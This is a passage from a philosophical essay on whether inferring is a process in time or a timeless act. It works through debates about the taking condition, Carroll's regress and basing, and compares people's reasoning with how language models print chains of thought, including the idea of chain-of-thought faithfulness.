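# Is Reasoning a Process in Time or an Interpretation Given Afterwards? People and Language Models

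## What is being disputed, and how a model prints its steps

Reasoning is trying to settle a question by thinking it through. It often ends with someone inferring, or coming to accept one thing on the basis of others. Philosophers disagree about what inferring is. Some think it is a process that runs from premises to conclusion, some think it is an act that takes no time, and some think the "steps" belong to an account people later use to understand or defend a conclusion they already hold. The dispute began with people but now extends to language models, the programs behind chatbots, because many of them print intermediate steps before an answer.

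Three people each say, "91 is 7 times 13, so it is not prime." Dina tried divisors in turn, ruling out 2, 3 and 5 before finding that 7 goes in exactly thirteen times. Remy remembered from school that 91 looks prime but isn't, and he worked out the factors only when somebody asked him why. Gus had a hunch that 91 was not prime, then looked for factors to support it and found them. All three are right, but a listener who heard only the sentence could not tell which of them was speaking, and a language model can print the same sentence.

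### Time, production and report

Arguments over cases like these tend to mix up three questions. The first is whether inferring takes time. The second is whether the steps a person cites produced the conclusion or the person supplied them later. The third is whether a person's description of the steps matches what happened.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Gus can say, "I guessed, and then I looked for factors," and his report is accurate even though his factors came too late to produce his verdict. Dina's divisions did produce her verdict, but if she tells a friend a week later that she saw 7 times 13 at a glance, her report is false.

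Whether inferring takes time is a separate question from both. If it takes no time, Dina accepted the verdict instantly once she had the factors, but her search still took perhaps twenty seconds and still led her to the verdict. If it does take time, Gus still found his factors only after reaching his verdict. Speed is also not much of a guide to whether reasoning produced a conclusion. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, describes waking up, recalling that it rained last night, adding that rain wets the streets, and concluding that the streets are wet. He calls the episode quick and relatively automatic, but he still counts it as a conscious, voluntary inference from those two premises. Someone else might think about 91 for an hour, give up, guess, and only then find the factors.

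Part of the confusion comes from the word "so". A person who says "91 is 7 times 13, so it is not prime" may be giving a proof or describing how they reached that conclusion. The proof is equally good from all three people, but as a description of their thinking, the sentence fits Dina (though it leaves out 2, 3 and 5) and is misleading for Remy and Gus.

### Arguments, and the reasons people hold beliefs for

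An argument, in the sense of that proof, is an abstract structure of premises, intermediate steps and a conclusion that nobody need ever have gone through. Reasoning is something people do. Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, warned against identifying the two and took reasoning to be a procedure for revising one's beliefs. He argued that rules of logic differ from rules for believing. If *p* is true, and *if p then q* is true, then *q* must be true, but a person who believes the first two need not go on to believe *q*. It may be absurd, in which case the sensible thing may be to give up *p*, or it may be true but too trivial to store in a finite memory. If Dina had read in a trusted book that 91 is prime, her discovery about 7 and 13 would show her that she had to give up some belief, but logic alone would not determine which one.

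In a handout titled *Moral Reasoning* (2011), Harman also pointed out that people need not reason in the order of the argument, and that the conclusion of their reasoning may not be the conclusion of the argument. His example is inference to the best explanation. A person who sees wet streets and concludes that it rained starts with the streets, but the explanation she accepts starts with the rain.

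Boghossian defines inference as a thinker starting with some beliefs and changing them "after a process of reasoning". This wording nearly assumes that reasoning is a process in time, which is the point in dispute. Defining inference as "coming to accept one thing on the basis of others" leaves that question open. Many philosophers would also require the taking condition, which says that whoever infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and accept the conclusion for that reason.

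The remaining phrase, "on the basis of", refers to basing, the relation between a belief and the reasons for which a person actually holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* contrasts these with good reasons that the person has but that play no part in justifying the belief. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) distinguishes four kinds of theory about what the relation is. On causal accounts, the reason must cause the belief in the right way, since a reason can also cause a belief by accident. On doxastic accounts, the reason must seem to the person to be a good one. On dispositional accounts, basing depends on whether the person would revise or drop the belief if they lost the reason. On the fourth kind of account, it depends on what the person would say if asked to defend the belief.

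If basing is a matter of what he would say in defence, Gus now bases his verdict on the factors, because he would cite them. A doxastic account gives the same result, since the factors seem to him an excellent reason. On the dispositional account, the answer depends on what Gus would do if someone showed him that he had multiplied wrongly. If he would keep his verdict and look for other factors, he still believes on a hunch. On a causal account, the answer depends on whether a reason must produce a belief or may merely sustain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's discussion of a causal theory by the philosopher Ru Ye allows for a person who acquires a belief first and bases it on a reason only later. So Gus may now base his belief on the factors even though it began as a guess.

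Remy's case raises a different difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that most people cannot recall how they came to believe that tigers are native to Asia, yet they seem justified in believing it. Some philosophers reply that such a belief is still based on whatever originally caused it. Others doubt that a reason someone no longer has can justify anything, and suggest that these people rely on the past reliability of their feeling of certainty. Remy may once have done the division himself or taken a teacher's word for it. Either way, the factors he gives when asked did not prompt his answer today.

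Post hoc reasoning means producing reasons for a conclusion after reaching it some other way. Gus did this, and Remy did it when asked. Such reasons can still be good, since 7 times 13 is a complete proof no matter who finds it or when. Post hoc reasoning is more worrying if, as Harman claimed, people typically invent reasons on the spot when challenged and produce others if the first ones prove inadequate. He gave no data for this in the handout, but if he is right, many of the reasons people cite fail the dispositional test that Gus might pass.

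### Verbs and time

Philosophers have mostly used grammar to study whether inferring takes time, because verbs relate to time in different ways. Zeno Vendler in 1957 and Anthony Kenny in 1963 developed classifications of verbs that are still in use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002) illustrates the usual four classes with a walker called Anita, and each class has a parallel in Dina's arithmetic.

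| Class | Anita on the mountain | Dina and 91 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | knowing the shortest way | knowing that 91 is not prime | no ordinary continuous form: nobody "is knowing" it |
| Activity | walking uphill | thinking about 91 | she can do it "for an hour" |
| Accomplishment | climbing the mountain | working through the primes from 2 to 7 | she can do it "in an hour", and at some point she was doing it but had not done it |
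| Achievement | reaching the top | hitting on 7 | it happens at a moment, with no stretch during which it is partly done |

Any stretch of an activity is the same activity, so if Anita is walking uphill, she has already walked uphill. An accomplishment has a built-in end. If a storm turns Anita back at noon, she was climbing the mountain but never climbed it. The phrase "in an hour" also goes with achievements, as when Anita reaches the top in an hour, but there it measures the time until she reaches it. Kenny grouped accomplishments and achievements together as "performances" because both bring something to completion, but the difference between them matters a great deal in a dispute about duration.

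A process, as the term is used here, unfolds through phases and can be under way but unfinished. Dina's trial divisions are a process, and so is her reasoning as a whole, since she can think about 91, stop to answer the phone, and resume with the divisor 5. Inferring is harder to classify. Swartz (1993), in *Getting from P to Q*, reports an argument by D. G. Brown, who noticed in the 1950s that "I am inferring" has no natural use and concluded that inferring is not an activity. Brown did not think it was an action either, because a person who considers whether *q* follows from *p* either sees that it does or doesn't, and has nothing to decide. Swartz still called inferring an "act", though he admitted that he was stretching the word, and he agreed that it does not seem to take any appreciable time. But an inference can be dated. In Swartz's example, a woman notices at 2:03 p.m. that nobody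 has emptied the mailbox and infers that a postal strike has begun.

All this makes inferring look like an achievement, more like reaching the top than climbing. But many philosophers have assumed the opposite. *The process of inference* describes an approach that took hold in the later twentieth century, in which philosophers first explained states of belief and then identified inferences with certain processes of belief revision. The grammar is also weaker evidence than it looks. If inferring were a process that lasted a quarter of a second, English speakers would rarely need to say that they were in the middle of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a general doubt about whether differences between verbs reveal differences between kinds of event.

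### How a model makes a chain of thought

A chain of thought is the text that a language model prints between the question and its final answer. The model produces this text one token at a time, so the printing clearly takes time. A token can be a word, part of a word, a numeral or a punctuation mark.

Suppose the sequence so far is a user's question about 91 followed by the words "91 is 7 times". The model runs the whole sequence once through its layers, a fixed stack of calculations. This run is called a forward pass. It produces a probability for every token that could come next, perhaps 95 per cent for "13" and small probabilities for thousands of others. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the end. The longer sequence, now ending in "13", becomes the input to the next forward pass, and the loop continues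 until the answer is complete.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as a formula:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

Here $S_0$ is the user's input, $S_k$ is the sequence after $k$ rounds, $M$ is one forward pass together with the sampling of a token, and $\oplus$ means "add to the end". Only the sequence carries information from one round to the next. In practice, programs store some of the model's internal values to save work, but Levy and colleagues note that the model could recompute them from the tokens, so the store adds no information.

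They compare a model to a person working on a problem at a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board, think, and add one word. The interval corresponds to the limited amount of work a model can do in one forward pass. The person would write down intermediate results for later use, but might also do several sums in their head and write only the last one, or use private abbreviations that a visitor would misread. Someone using an ordinary notepad differs from this person because the notepad supplements a memory that they keep.

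Because of this loop, a printed token can affect only what comes after it. If a model prints "91 is 7 times 13, so it is not prime", the factors were part of the input to the forward pass that produced "not". If it prints "91 is not prime, because it is 7 times 13", the factors were not yet in the input, so any use the model made of them to reach its answer happened inside its layers. Even in the first case, it takes an experiment to find out whether the model used the factors.

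Levy and colleagues give the printed symbols two names for this reason. They call the symbols reasoning tokens when treating them as input to the model's next computation, and reasoning text when treating them as sentences that a reader understands. The question of production is about the tokens, for example whether "7 times 13" helped to bring about "not prime". Researchers use the term faithfulness for the accuracy of the text, meaning the degree to which a chain of thought states what actually produced the answer. The tokens can help produce an answer even when the text misreports how it was produced, just as a private abbreviation on the whiteboard may be useful to the writer and still mislead the visitor.

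Developers use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models" to write long chains of reasoning. The model attempts many problems, and training makes the kinds of output that earned a reward more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI, describes an early version called R1-Zero. DeepSeek-AI rewarded it only for correct final answers and for enclosing its reasoning in the required tags, and put no constraint on the reasoning itself. As training went on, R1-Zero's responses grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens.

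Engineers use the word "inference" in their own sense, which causes confusion in this subject. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines it, for large language models, as using a trained model to generate a response to a prompt. The term distinguishes this from training and covers every output, whatever its content. A model that prints "Good morning" has performed inference in this sense, even though the output contains no premises or conclusion.

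## The view that inferring is a process from premises to conclusion

Boghossian based his definition of inference on Harman's 1986 phrase "reasoned change in view", and a change has an earlier state and a later one. In Boghossian's example of the rainy night, he remembers the rain first and then forms the belief about the streets, in time to affect his choice of shoes. According to *Who is a Reasoner?*, a paper about which thinkers count as reasoning, most philosophers who write on the subject share this picture and think of reasoning as passing gradually through the premises and ending in the conclusion.

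This view fits slow, deliberate reasoning best. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, describes the stages of what he calls reasoning 2.0. A thinker considers something she believes, *p*, and asks herself what follows from it. It strikes her that *q* follows. She then asks whether *q* is plausible, or whether it would be more sensible to give up *p*, and only then accepts *q*. Boghossian thinks many people did something like this before the 2016 American election, when they asked whether the evidence really showed that Donald Trump could not win. These stages take effort, and the thinker could be interrupted after any of them, so she can have started reasoning without having finished.

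Long proofs show the same thing on a larger scale. Nobody can hold all the steps of a long proof in mind, so people write them down and look back at them. That seems to make the conclusion depend on memory as well as on the proof. Boghossian answers with a distinction from the philosopher Tyler Burge. Memory can supply a premise, as when Dina argues from the fact that she remembers multiplying 7 by 13. It can also keep an earlier result available, so that she argues from "7 times 13 is 91" without using her memory as a premise. On this view, a long proof can justify its conclusion as well as a short one does, even if it is interrupted.

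Boghossian concludes that a belief keeps its original basis, even after the person forgets that basis, unless they reconsider the matter. If Remy did the division at school, his belief about 91 still rests on that division. The argument depends on the traditional distinction between beliefs justified by experience and beliefs justified in some other way, which not everyone wants to keep. But if the argument is right, the process view could explain what Remy believes now, and whether he is justified in believing it, by the reasoning he went through decades ago.

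The case so far does not show that a single inference takes time. If Dina stops for the phone between dividing by 3 and dividing by 5, she has interrupted her reasoning, but she may not have interrupted an inference. Her reasoning could be a string of inferences that each take no time, with pauses between them. The philosopher Christian Kietzmann denies that inference is a process. Not everyone who uses the word "process" means to contradict him, since *Who is a Reasoner?* uses it in a thin sense that also covers events. To show that inferring itself has phases, a defender of the process view needs something that happens between holding the premises and accepting the conclusion. The best-known candidate comes from a different problem, how to tell inferring from one thought merely following another.

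### When one thought only triggers another

Boghossian imagines a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think "But there is so much suffering in the world." The first thought comes before the second and causes it, but he has not inferred the second from the first. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of transition between thoughts "mental jogging", and others have adopted the term.

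It is hard to say what the depressive's thinking lacks. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith proposed that mental states are reasoning when they interact because of their content. The depressive's thoughts meet that standard, since the content of his thought about fun makes him think of suffering. Requiring the first thought to support the second would exclude too much, because people often infer things from premises that do not support them. Boghossian points out that we can call such a transition bad only because it is reasoning, and that it would be unobjectionable as an association. His own answer is that the depressive does not *take* his fun to support the claim about suffering.

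Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, thinks the story leaves out too much to prove anything, because the man may regard his fun as an anomaly and infer from this that the world is full of suffering. Blake-Turner (2020), in *The Hereby-Commit Account of Inference*, gives a pair of cases that avoid this problem. Hermione and Ron both believe that whatever Harry, a renowned gourmet, recommends is delicious, and that Harry recommends burritos. Hermione infers that burritos are delicious. The same two beliefs remind Ron of a new burrito place, and its advertising convinces him that burritos are delicious. Both start with the same beliefs and reach the same conclusion, but Harry's recommendation supports only Hermione's.

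### Frege's definition and the taking condition

The German logician Gottlob Frege defined inferring as judging "because we are cognisant of other truths as providing a justification for it". Taken literally, this definition rules out inferring badly or from a false premise. If Gus multiplied wrongly and drew a conclusion from the result, he would not have inferred it. Boghossian kept the "because" but dropped the requirement that the premises be true. In his original version, which includes the taking condition, to infer *q* from *p* is to judge that *q* because one takes the presumed truth of *p* to support *q*.

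Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, pointed out that people also infer from things they merely suppose, sometimes to show that the supposition is false. He suggested replacing "judge" with "accept" and allowing the support to be "contextual", meaning that it may hold only within the supposition. In Boghossian's 2019 wording, the thinker takes the "accepted" truth of *p* to provide contextual support for accepting *q*.

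Many defenders of the taking condition also accept what Blake-Turner calls Priority, the claim that the taking comes before the conclusion and helps to cause it. This would fill the gap in the process view, because a single inference would then have a stage between premises and conclusion. Dina could hold her premises and see that they support the conclusion before drawing it.

Boghossian has several arguments for the taking condition. People put "so" or "therefore" before a conclusion, and those words seem to express that the premises support it. It would also be absurd for Dina to say, "91 is 7 times 13, so it is not prime, but that is a bad inference." Hlobil (2019), in *Inferring by Attaching Force*, adds that it would be just as irrational for her to draw the conclusion while suspending judgment on whether the inference is good. If inferring involves taking the premises to support the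 conclusion, she is contradicting a commitment she has already made.

Another argument concerns inferences that people cannot make. Boghossian assumes that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the axioms of arithmetic. An ordinary person still cannot infer it from them in a single step, even if she is willing to be irrational, though one can imagine a creature wired to make that transition. Boghossian thinks the person cannot make the inference because she is unable to take the axioms by themselves to support the theorem.

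Boghossian cares most about responsibility. People are answerable for how they reason, and he thinks this makes sense only if reasoning is something they do. Mark Richard disagrees. He compares a reasoner to a vice-president in charge of quality control, who is responsible for the widgets without assembling any. A process Richard is unaware of may produce a belief in him, which he can then check and decide whether to keep. Boghossian replies that this makes Richard responsible for the belief, as he would be even if it had popped into his head from nowhere, but not for the reasoning. That seems right about Richard's example, though it leaves open whether taking the premises to support the conclusion is the only thing that could make a person responsible for their reasoning.

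One objection is that people rarely notice themselves taking premises to support a conclusion. Boghossian concedes that nothing of the kind seems to occur in the rain example. He replies that a person surveying a room accepts a great many propositions without any distinctive feeling, and that someone who has learned to use a phone still follows the instructions long after they stop thinking about them. So taking might also happen unnoticed. But if this middle phase of an ordinary inference is undetectable, no one can defend the process view by citing the experience of going through it as evidence that inferring has phases.

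The word "because" raises a separate problem. Suppose Dina has found the factors of 91 and takes them to show that it is not prime, but has not yet drawn the conclusion. Her discovery excites her so much that she knocks a book off her desk. It falls open at a list of non-prime numbers, she sees 91 on it, and she believes the list. Her premises and her taking have caused her to believe the conclusion, but she did not infer it from the factors. Philosophers call this deviant causation, because the right causes produced the belief by the wrong route. Wright notes that the taking condition needs a distinction between deviant and normal routes, and there is no agreed way to draw it.

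### Carroll's regress

Lewis Carroll raised a deeper problem in 1895. Scholars have found several arguments in his text, and Blake-Turner uses one of them against Priority. The problem is to explain what the taking does once the thinker has it. A natural answer is that it works as one more premise. Suppose Dina's inference runs as follows.

- (A) 91 is 7 times 13.
- (B) A number that is the product of two smaller whole numbers is not prime.
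- (Z) So, 91 is not prime.

The regress then goes like this.

1. To infer Z from A and B, Dina must take A and B to support Z. Call this (C): "A and B support Z."
2. If C is a premise, she is now inferring Z from A, B and C.
3. That is a new inference, so it needs a taking of its own. C cannot serve, because it is only about A and B. Dina needs (D): "A, B and C support Z."
4. If D is a premise too, she is inferring Z from A, B, C and D, and she needs a further taking about all four.

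The series of takings has no last step, so if each one has to come before the conclusion, Dina must get through infinitely many of them before she can believe that 91 is not prime. But it takes her hardly any time. So at least some takings are not premises, and anyone who keeps the taking condition has to say what else they are.

### Rules and intuitions

In his earlier paper, Boghossian answered that taking guides a thinker as a rule does. A chess player who moves a bishop diagonally follows the rules without using them as premises in an argument. Broome gives a similar account, quoted by Siegel, in which reasoning is a rule-following operation on the contents of one's conscious attitudes. A falling stone also conforms to a rule, so Broome has to explain what following a rule adds to conforming to it. In the passages Hlobil cites, a person who follows a rule finds that what she does "seems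 right" relative to it, or is disposed to correct herself if it does not.

Wright thinks the regress comes back. If a rule guides Dina, some state of her mind must carry its content and control what she does. If that content is general, permitting any transition of a certain kind, she has to apply it to the case in hand. She must reason that transitions of this kind are permitted and this is one of them, so this one is permitted, which looks like another inference. If the content is instead specific to this one inference, a different problem arises. People can make endless new inferences, so they would have to derive each specific permission from something general, and that is an inference too. Making these steps unconscious does not help, because an unconscious system cannot finish an infinite task either.

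Wright allows one possible reply, that a state might control a person's thinking in line with its content without her having to process that content. But she would then be making rational moves without taking anything to support them, and Wright sees no reason why ordinary inferences should not work the same way.

Boghossian could accept the escape, since he treats rule-following as an "unanalyzable primitive", something that cannot be explained in other terms. Blake-Turner objects that this explains inference by something at least as mysterious and does not explain where takings come from. He also objects to any account with Priority. If being moved by premises alone is just being pushed around by causes, it is unclear why adding another cause would make this reasoning. The book falling off Dina's desk illustrates his point, since her taking was among the causes there but did not make the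 process reasoning.

In a note to the 2019 paper, Boghossian suggests that taking must rest on an intuition or insight that the premises support the conclusion. This would explain why people cannot infer Fermat's theorem directly from the axioms, and it would give takings a source other than inference, though he says in the same paper that he has not discussed the regress. Hlobil argues that taking cannot simply be an intuition. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two equal lines looks longer, yet a person can rationally believe that they are equal. But nobody can rationally draw a conclusion while believing that the inference is bad. So taking commits a person in a way that an intuition does not.

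A belief would commit her, but Hlobil argues that taking is not a belief either, because people can get beliefs from testimony. The mathematician G. H. Hardy once told Srinivasa Ramanujan that he had come in a taxi with a dull number, 1729. Ramanujan replied that it is the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). Hlobil supposes, for the sake of argument, that Ramanujan inferred this in one step from the number of the taxi. Hardy could believe on Ramanujan's word that the premise supports the conclusion, but he still could not make the same inference. He could only make a different one, with what Ramanujan had told him as an extra premise.

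These objections do not clearly apply to Boghossian's version, in which taking is backed by an intuition but is not itself one. Hlobil considers a mixed view, on which taking is a belief based on an intuition, and objects only that its defenders would have to explain why inferring requires anything so complicated. I think the mixed view survives that objection, but Blake-Turner's still applies, because an intuition that comes first and then produces the conclusion is another prior cause.

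### Commitment in the act itself

Hlobil and Blake-Turner both keep the taking condition and give up Priority. Hlobil starts from judging. To judge that 91 is not prime is to take it to be true, and this taking is the way the person relates to the thought, not a second judgment behind it. He proposes that inferring is likewise a single act, in which a person attaches what he calls inferential force to a whole argument. Anyone who believes the premises and attaches this force to the argument necessarily believes the conclusion. Since the taking and the inferring are the same act, no earlier taking is needed and the regress does not start. This also explains why Hardy could not get the taking from Ramanujan, since testimony passes on propositions and the taking is an act.

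Blake-Turner holds that the premise-beliefs cause the conclusion-belief, and that in an inference this transition itself constitutes taking the premises to support the conclusion. He compares it to nodding when someone asks whether you promise to deliver a message. The nod creates the commitment, which need not have existed before. In the same way, Hermione commits herself to Harry's recommendation supporting her conclusion *by* drawing that conclusion. When people judge beforehand that their premises support a conclusion, Blake-Turner treats that judgment as another ordinary premise, and thinks they must still commit themselves in drawing the conclusion.

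Blake-Turner and Hlobil both stop the regress by removing the middle phase that made a single inference look like a process. Blake-Turner still describes inference as a causal process that ends in an act, so on his account the premises come first and cause the conclusion. Hlobil treats inference as a single act, which could equally be instantaneous.

Each account also leaves something unexplained. Blake-Turner finds the notion of attaching force obscure. His own account depends on when a transition amounts to a commitment, and he leaves open whether anyone can fully state the conditions for that without mentioning inference. To rule out deviant causation, he holds that the whole transition constitutes the taking, rather than just the final belief, which is meant to keep premises and conclusion close enough together. He leaves the argument that this works to another paper.

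### Wright's doubts about a common process

Wright questions whether inferring is a single process. Someone may infer a conclusion from premises she believes. She may work out what follows from a supposition without believing any of it. Or she may suppose that a number is divisible by 6, derive that it is even, and conclude that *if* a number is divisible by 6, it is even. By then she has dropped the supposition, and her conclusion does not depend on it. Wright looked for a process that all these cases share and found it "utterly elusive". Some of them may involve an orderly series of thoughts, with a feeling of discipline about the sequence, but he does not think this is essential.

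He does not conclude that a general definition is impossible. Changing "judge" to "accept" lets the definition cover suppositions, and in the last case he thinks the woman infers her conditional from her earlier judgment that the derivation was valid. But then the relation between acceptances unites the cases, and a defender of the process view cannot assume the same events occur in all of them.

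Wright's own suggestion, the Simple Proposal, drops the taking condition. On this proposal, a person infers *q* from *p* when she accepts *p*, moves to accept *q*, and does so for the reason that she accepts *p*. He compares this to a woman who wants a beer, believes there is some in the fridge, and goes to the kitchen. Her desire and belief fully explain the trip. She does not need to think they are good reasons for it, and a child or a clever dog can act for reasons without having the concept of a reason. Acting on her beliefs and desires is also not a rule she might have failed to adopt, because if she never acted on them, there would be no basis for saying she had them. Wright thinks basic rules of inference have the same status.

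He admits that this fits good inferences better than bad ones. Some people regularly reason, "If a number ends in 0, it is divisible by 5. This number does not end in 0, so it is not divisible by 5." This is a mistake, since 35 does not end in 0 but is divisible by 5, and a mistaken pattern can hardly be a condition of having beliefs. He also has no account of what it is to do something for one reason rather than another, so he leaves the difference between a normal and a deviant route unexplained.

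### Bare inferential transitions

In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum try to supply a mechanism. They define a "bare inferential transition" from one mental state to another by three conditions.

1. Both states are discursive, which means that they are built out of parts in the way a sentence is. A picture of a banana can be cut up anywhere, but a sentence about bananas has only certain correct divisions.
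2. The mind's architecture has a rule built into it, such that the structure of the starting state fits the "if" part of the rule and the structure of the resulting state fits the "then" part.
3. No intervening factor is responsible for the transition.

Suppose Dina thinks IF 7 DIVIDES 91, THEN 91 IS NOT PRIME, and also 7 DIVIDES 91. Both thoughts have sentence-like parts, and together they have the form *if p then q*, and *p*. By the built-in rule modus ponens, a mind holding thoughts of that form will, other things being equal, produce *q*, so Dina thinks 91 IS NOT PRIME. If nothing else caused the change, she has made a bare inferential transition. The rule depends only on the form of her thoughts, so it would work equally well on thoughts about rain. Because she never has to represent the rule, it is not a premise, and Carroll's regress does not begin.

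Inferences and associations respond differently to evidence. If Dina learned that the bananas she had seen were a hoax and that real ones are red, she would stop inferring that something is yellow from its being a banana. Evidence does not break an association, which weakens only when someone repeatedly encounters one of the two things without the other.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite experiments. In 2012, Reverberi and colleagues showed people a sentence of the form "If *p* then *q*" for 2.5 seconds, then flashed *p* for 50 milliseconds, masked to keep it out of awareness. This made *q* easier to process, but flashing *q* did not make *p* easier to process, although both had appeared in the sentence. A plain association between *p* and *q* should work in both directions, so the result is good evidence that something in the mind responds to logical form without conscious reflection.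 It is weaker evidence of inferring, since a thought can become easier to process without the person accepting it.

The definition excludes, or at least redescribes, some ordinary inferences. Going from "this apple is red" to "this apple is coloured" depends on the meaning of the words, not on a purely formal rule. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that a person who infers this must also have the thought that red things are coloured, and that otherwise she is merely associating. They accept that experiments could prove them wrong. Requiring sentence-like structure would also exclude inference by similarity, on which the philosopher Cameron Buckner bases his account. Mistakes count as performance errors, in which another system or a lower-level disturbance, such as a blow to the head, disrupts normal operation. Deviant routes presumably fall under the condition about intervening factors, but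 it is unclear from that condition which factors count.

Boghossian would say that a person is not responsible for transitions built into her. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum partly answer this objection by adding "rich" inferential transitions, which the person is also disposed to endorse by thinking "*p*, therefore *q*". A logician who rejects modus ponens might still go through the bare transition, because her mind works that way, but she would not endorse it. But they deny that the step to the conclusion is an intentional act. They find it hard to imagine someone attending to *p* and to *if p then q*, with nothing interfering, and deciding not to conclude that *q*. If they are right, inferring is a causal transition with an order in time, but not something a person carries out in stages.

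### Inference without self-awareness, and rational causation

Siegel goes further and says people can infer without knowing what they are inferring from. In one of her examples, you are in line at a post office and the clerk strikes you as kind. You are responding to her tone of voice, her expressions and the way she handles the packages, but you couldn't identify these as your reasons. Siegel counts this as inference because your belief is only as good as those grounds. If the clerk handles packages gently out of habit, your belief is badly supported even if you don't know it.

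One could save the taking condition by saying that you take *some* features of the clerk to show that she is kind. Siegel replies that the tone of voice and the other features produced your belief, not this vague thought. One could instead say that you take those particular features to show her kindness, but in a way you cannot become aware of. Siegel does not rule this out, but she finds it hard to say what it adds to the fact that you responded to those features.

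Siegel proposes that inferring is a distinctive kind of response to information, and she explains it by contrast. A person who silently says a sentence ending in "room" and then thinks of one ending in "moon" may be responding to the sound. A person who knows that a café closes on Mondays and still plans to have lunch there on Monday has failed to respond to what she knows, which is different from inferring badly from it. These contrasts help, but Siegel deliberately offers no analysis of the response itself, and she doubts that one can explain responding to evidence in other psychological terms. Without an analysis, we also have no test for whether a causal route is deviant.

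Boghossian has a reply to cases like the post office. Richard describes seeing two acquaintances at conventions over the years and one day realising that they are sleeping together, without being able to say how he knew. Boghossian calls this an intuition with a causal history and denies that it is an inference from unknown premises. *Who is a Reasoner?* sides with Siegel and argues that Boghossian's restriction leaves out too much of what psychologists study. It cites a 2002 experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király, in which 14-month-old infants watched an adult switch on a light panel with her head. The infants copied her when her hands had been free, but not when they had been occupied. It is natural to describe the infants as reasoning that she must have had a purpose in using her head, though they could hardly have stated the premises. The experiment does not refute Boghossian, since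 there may be an explanation that does not involve inference, but it makes his restriction look more like a choice about what to study than a discovery about inference.

Koziolek (2021), in *Inferring as a way of knowing*, bases his account on the difference between normal and deviant causation. Some beliefs *rationally* cause another when they cause it in a way that produces knowledge or could produce it. Dina's factors rationally cause her verdict when she works it out, but not when the book falls off her desk. This condition alone would exclude many bad inferences, so Koziolek adds an alternative. A person also infers when her beliefs deviantly cause another belief and she thereby comes to believe, mistakenly, that they caused it rationally. If the accident with the book gave Dina that false impression, she would apparently count as having inferred her verdict from the factors.

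Koziolek can therefore say what makes a route deviant, which the other accounts mostly leave open. But he has to explain inference in terms of knowledge, and Blake-Turner objects both to treating knowledge as basic and to splitting inference into two kinds. For the second kind, whether someone inferred also depends partly on what she believes about the causes of her own belief, and people can be wrong about those causes.

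## The view that inferring takes no time

Defenders of the process view have had trouble finding a middle phase in a single inference. Perhaps there is none. Kietzmann (2021), in *Inference Is Not a Process*, argues that an inference cannot take time at all:

1. Processes take time.
2. Inferences cannot take time.
3. So inferring is not a process.

He calls both premises conceptual observations, so he is not making a claim about speed. If a psychologist found that people took 300 milliseconds to draw a simple conclusion, he could answer that they spent the time on something else, such as recalling a premise. His claim covers only conscious, active changes of belief, the kind of inference Boghossian had in mind. It leaves open how long an unconscious mechanism might need.

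The first premise depends on what "process" means. *Who is a Reasoner?* and *What's So Special About Reasoning?* (2023) both use the word in a thin sense. In the second paper, it means only "a set of states and state transitions or operations". Such a set could include a transition that takes no time, so Kietzmann's argument does not apply to processes in this sense. He is arguing against people who think inferring unfolds over time, and he complains that they assume this without defending it.

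The oldest support for the second premise is grammatical. Hunter's *Inference as a mental act* quotes the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who observed in 1949 that nobody can sensibly say, "I began to deduce, but had not time to finish." Ryle compared reaching a conclusion to arriving in London or checkmating a king. He also denied that inferring is an instantaneous operation. Arriving in London is not a journey at all, even a very short one. So "inferring takes no time" can mean either that inferring is over in an instant or that it is not the sort of thing that can be quick or slow.

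As with the verb classes, how people talk is weak evidence about the mind. But Kietzmann also holds that a person must have all the premises in mind when drawing a conclusion. An audience member gave him an apparent counterexample.

### The week's receipts

A shopkeeper adds up her week's takings in her head. She reads in her records that she received $429.24 on Monday and $83.90 on Tuesday, and adds the two amounts. Then she looks up Wednesday's figure, $638.19, and adds that. She continues through the rest of the week and concludes that she took $1,943.74. She has inferred the total from her beliefs about the separate days. But by the time she reaches the total, she may have forgotten Monday's figure, or may even believe that it was $233.39.

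This looks like one inference spread over several minutes, in which the shopkeeper no longer has a premise in mind when she reaches the conclusion. Kietzmann replies that she works in steps. After adding Tuesday's takings she has a subtotal of $513.14, and after adding Wednesday's she has $1,151.33. To get the second subtotal she needs the first one and Wednesday's takings, but she no longer needs Monday's. At each step, she must have in mind everything that goes into the new subtotal.

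The reply does defend that requirement, since it is hard to see how she could add Wednesday's takings to a subtotal she had forgotten. But it does not show that the steps take no time. Adding $638.19 to $513.14 takes work, and the phone could ring after she had added the cents but before she had added the dollars. Kietzmann could keep dividing the step until he reached sums like 3 plus 8, but most adults remember that the answer is 11, so it is unclear whether a step that small is an inference at all, instantaneous or not.

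Having the premises in mind together also does not mean that drawing the conclusion takes no time. The shopkeeper could keep both amounts in mind for five seconds while she added them. To rule out an inference that lasts five seconds, Kietzmann needs to say that she infers only when she has the answer, not while she is adding. He may be right, but the receipts case does not show it. His reply answers the counterexample, but his second premise still needs other support.

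### Thoughts without successive parts

The philosopher Peter Geach had reached a similar view in the 1950s and 1960s by thinking about single judgments. *On the Processuality of Thought*, a conference abstract, sets out and defends his position. Geach called a judgment a "non-successive unity", meaning that its parts, unlike the words of a spoken sentence, do not come one after another. He was disagreeing with William James, who held that the thought that the pack of cards is on the table has successive phases, in which elements corresponding to the different words become prominent in turn.

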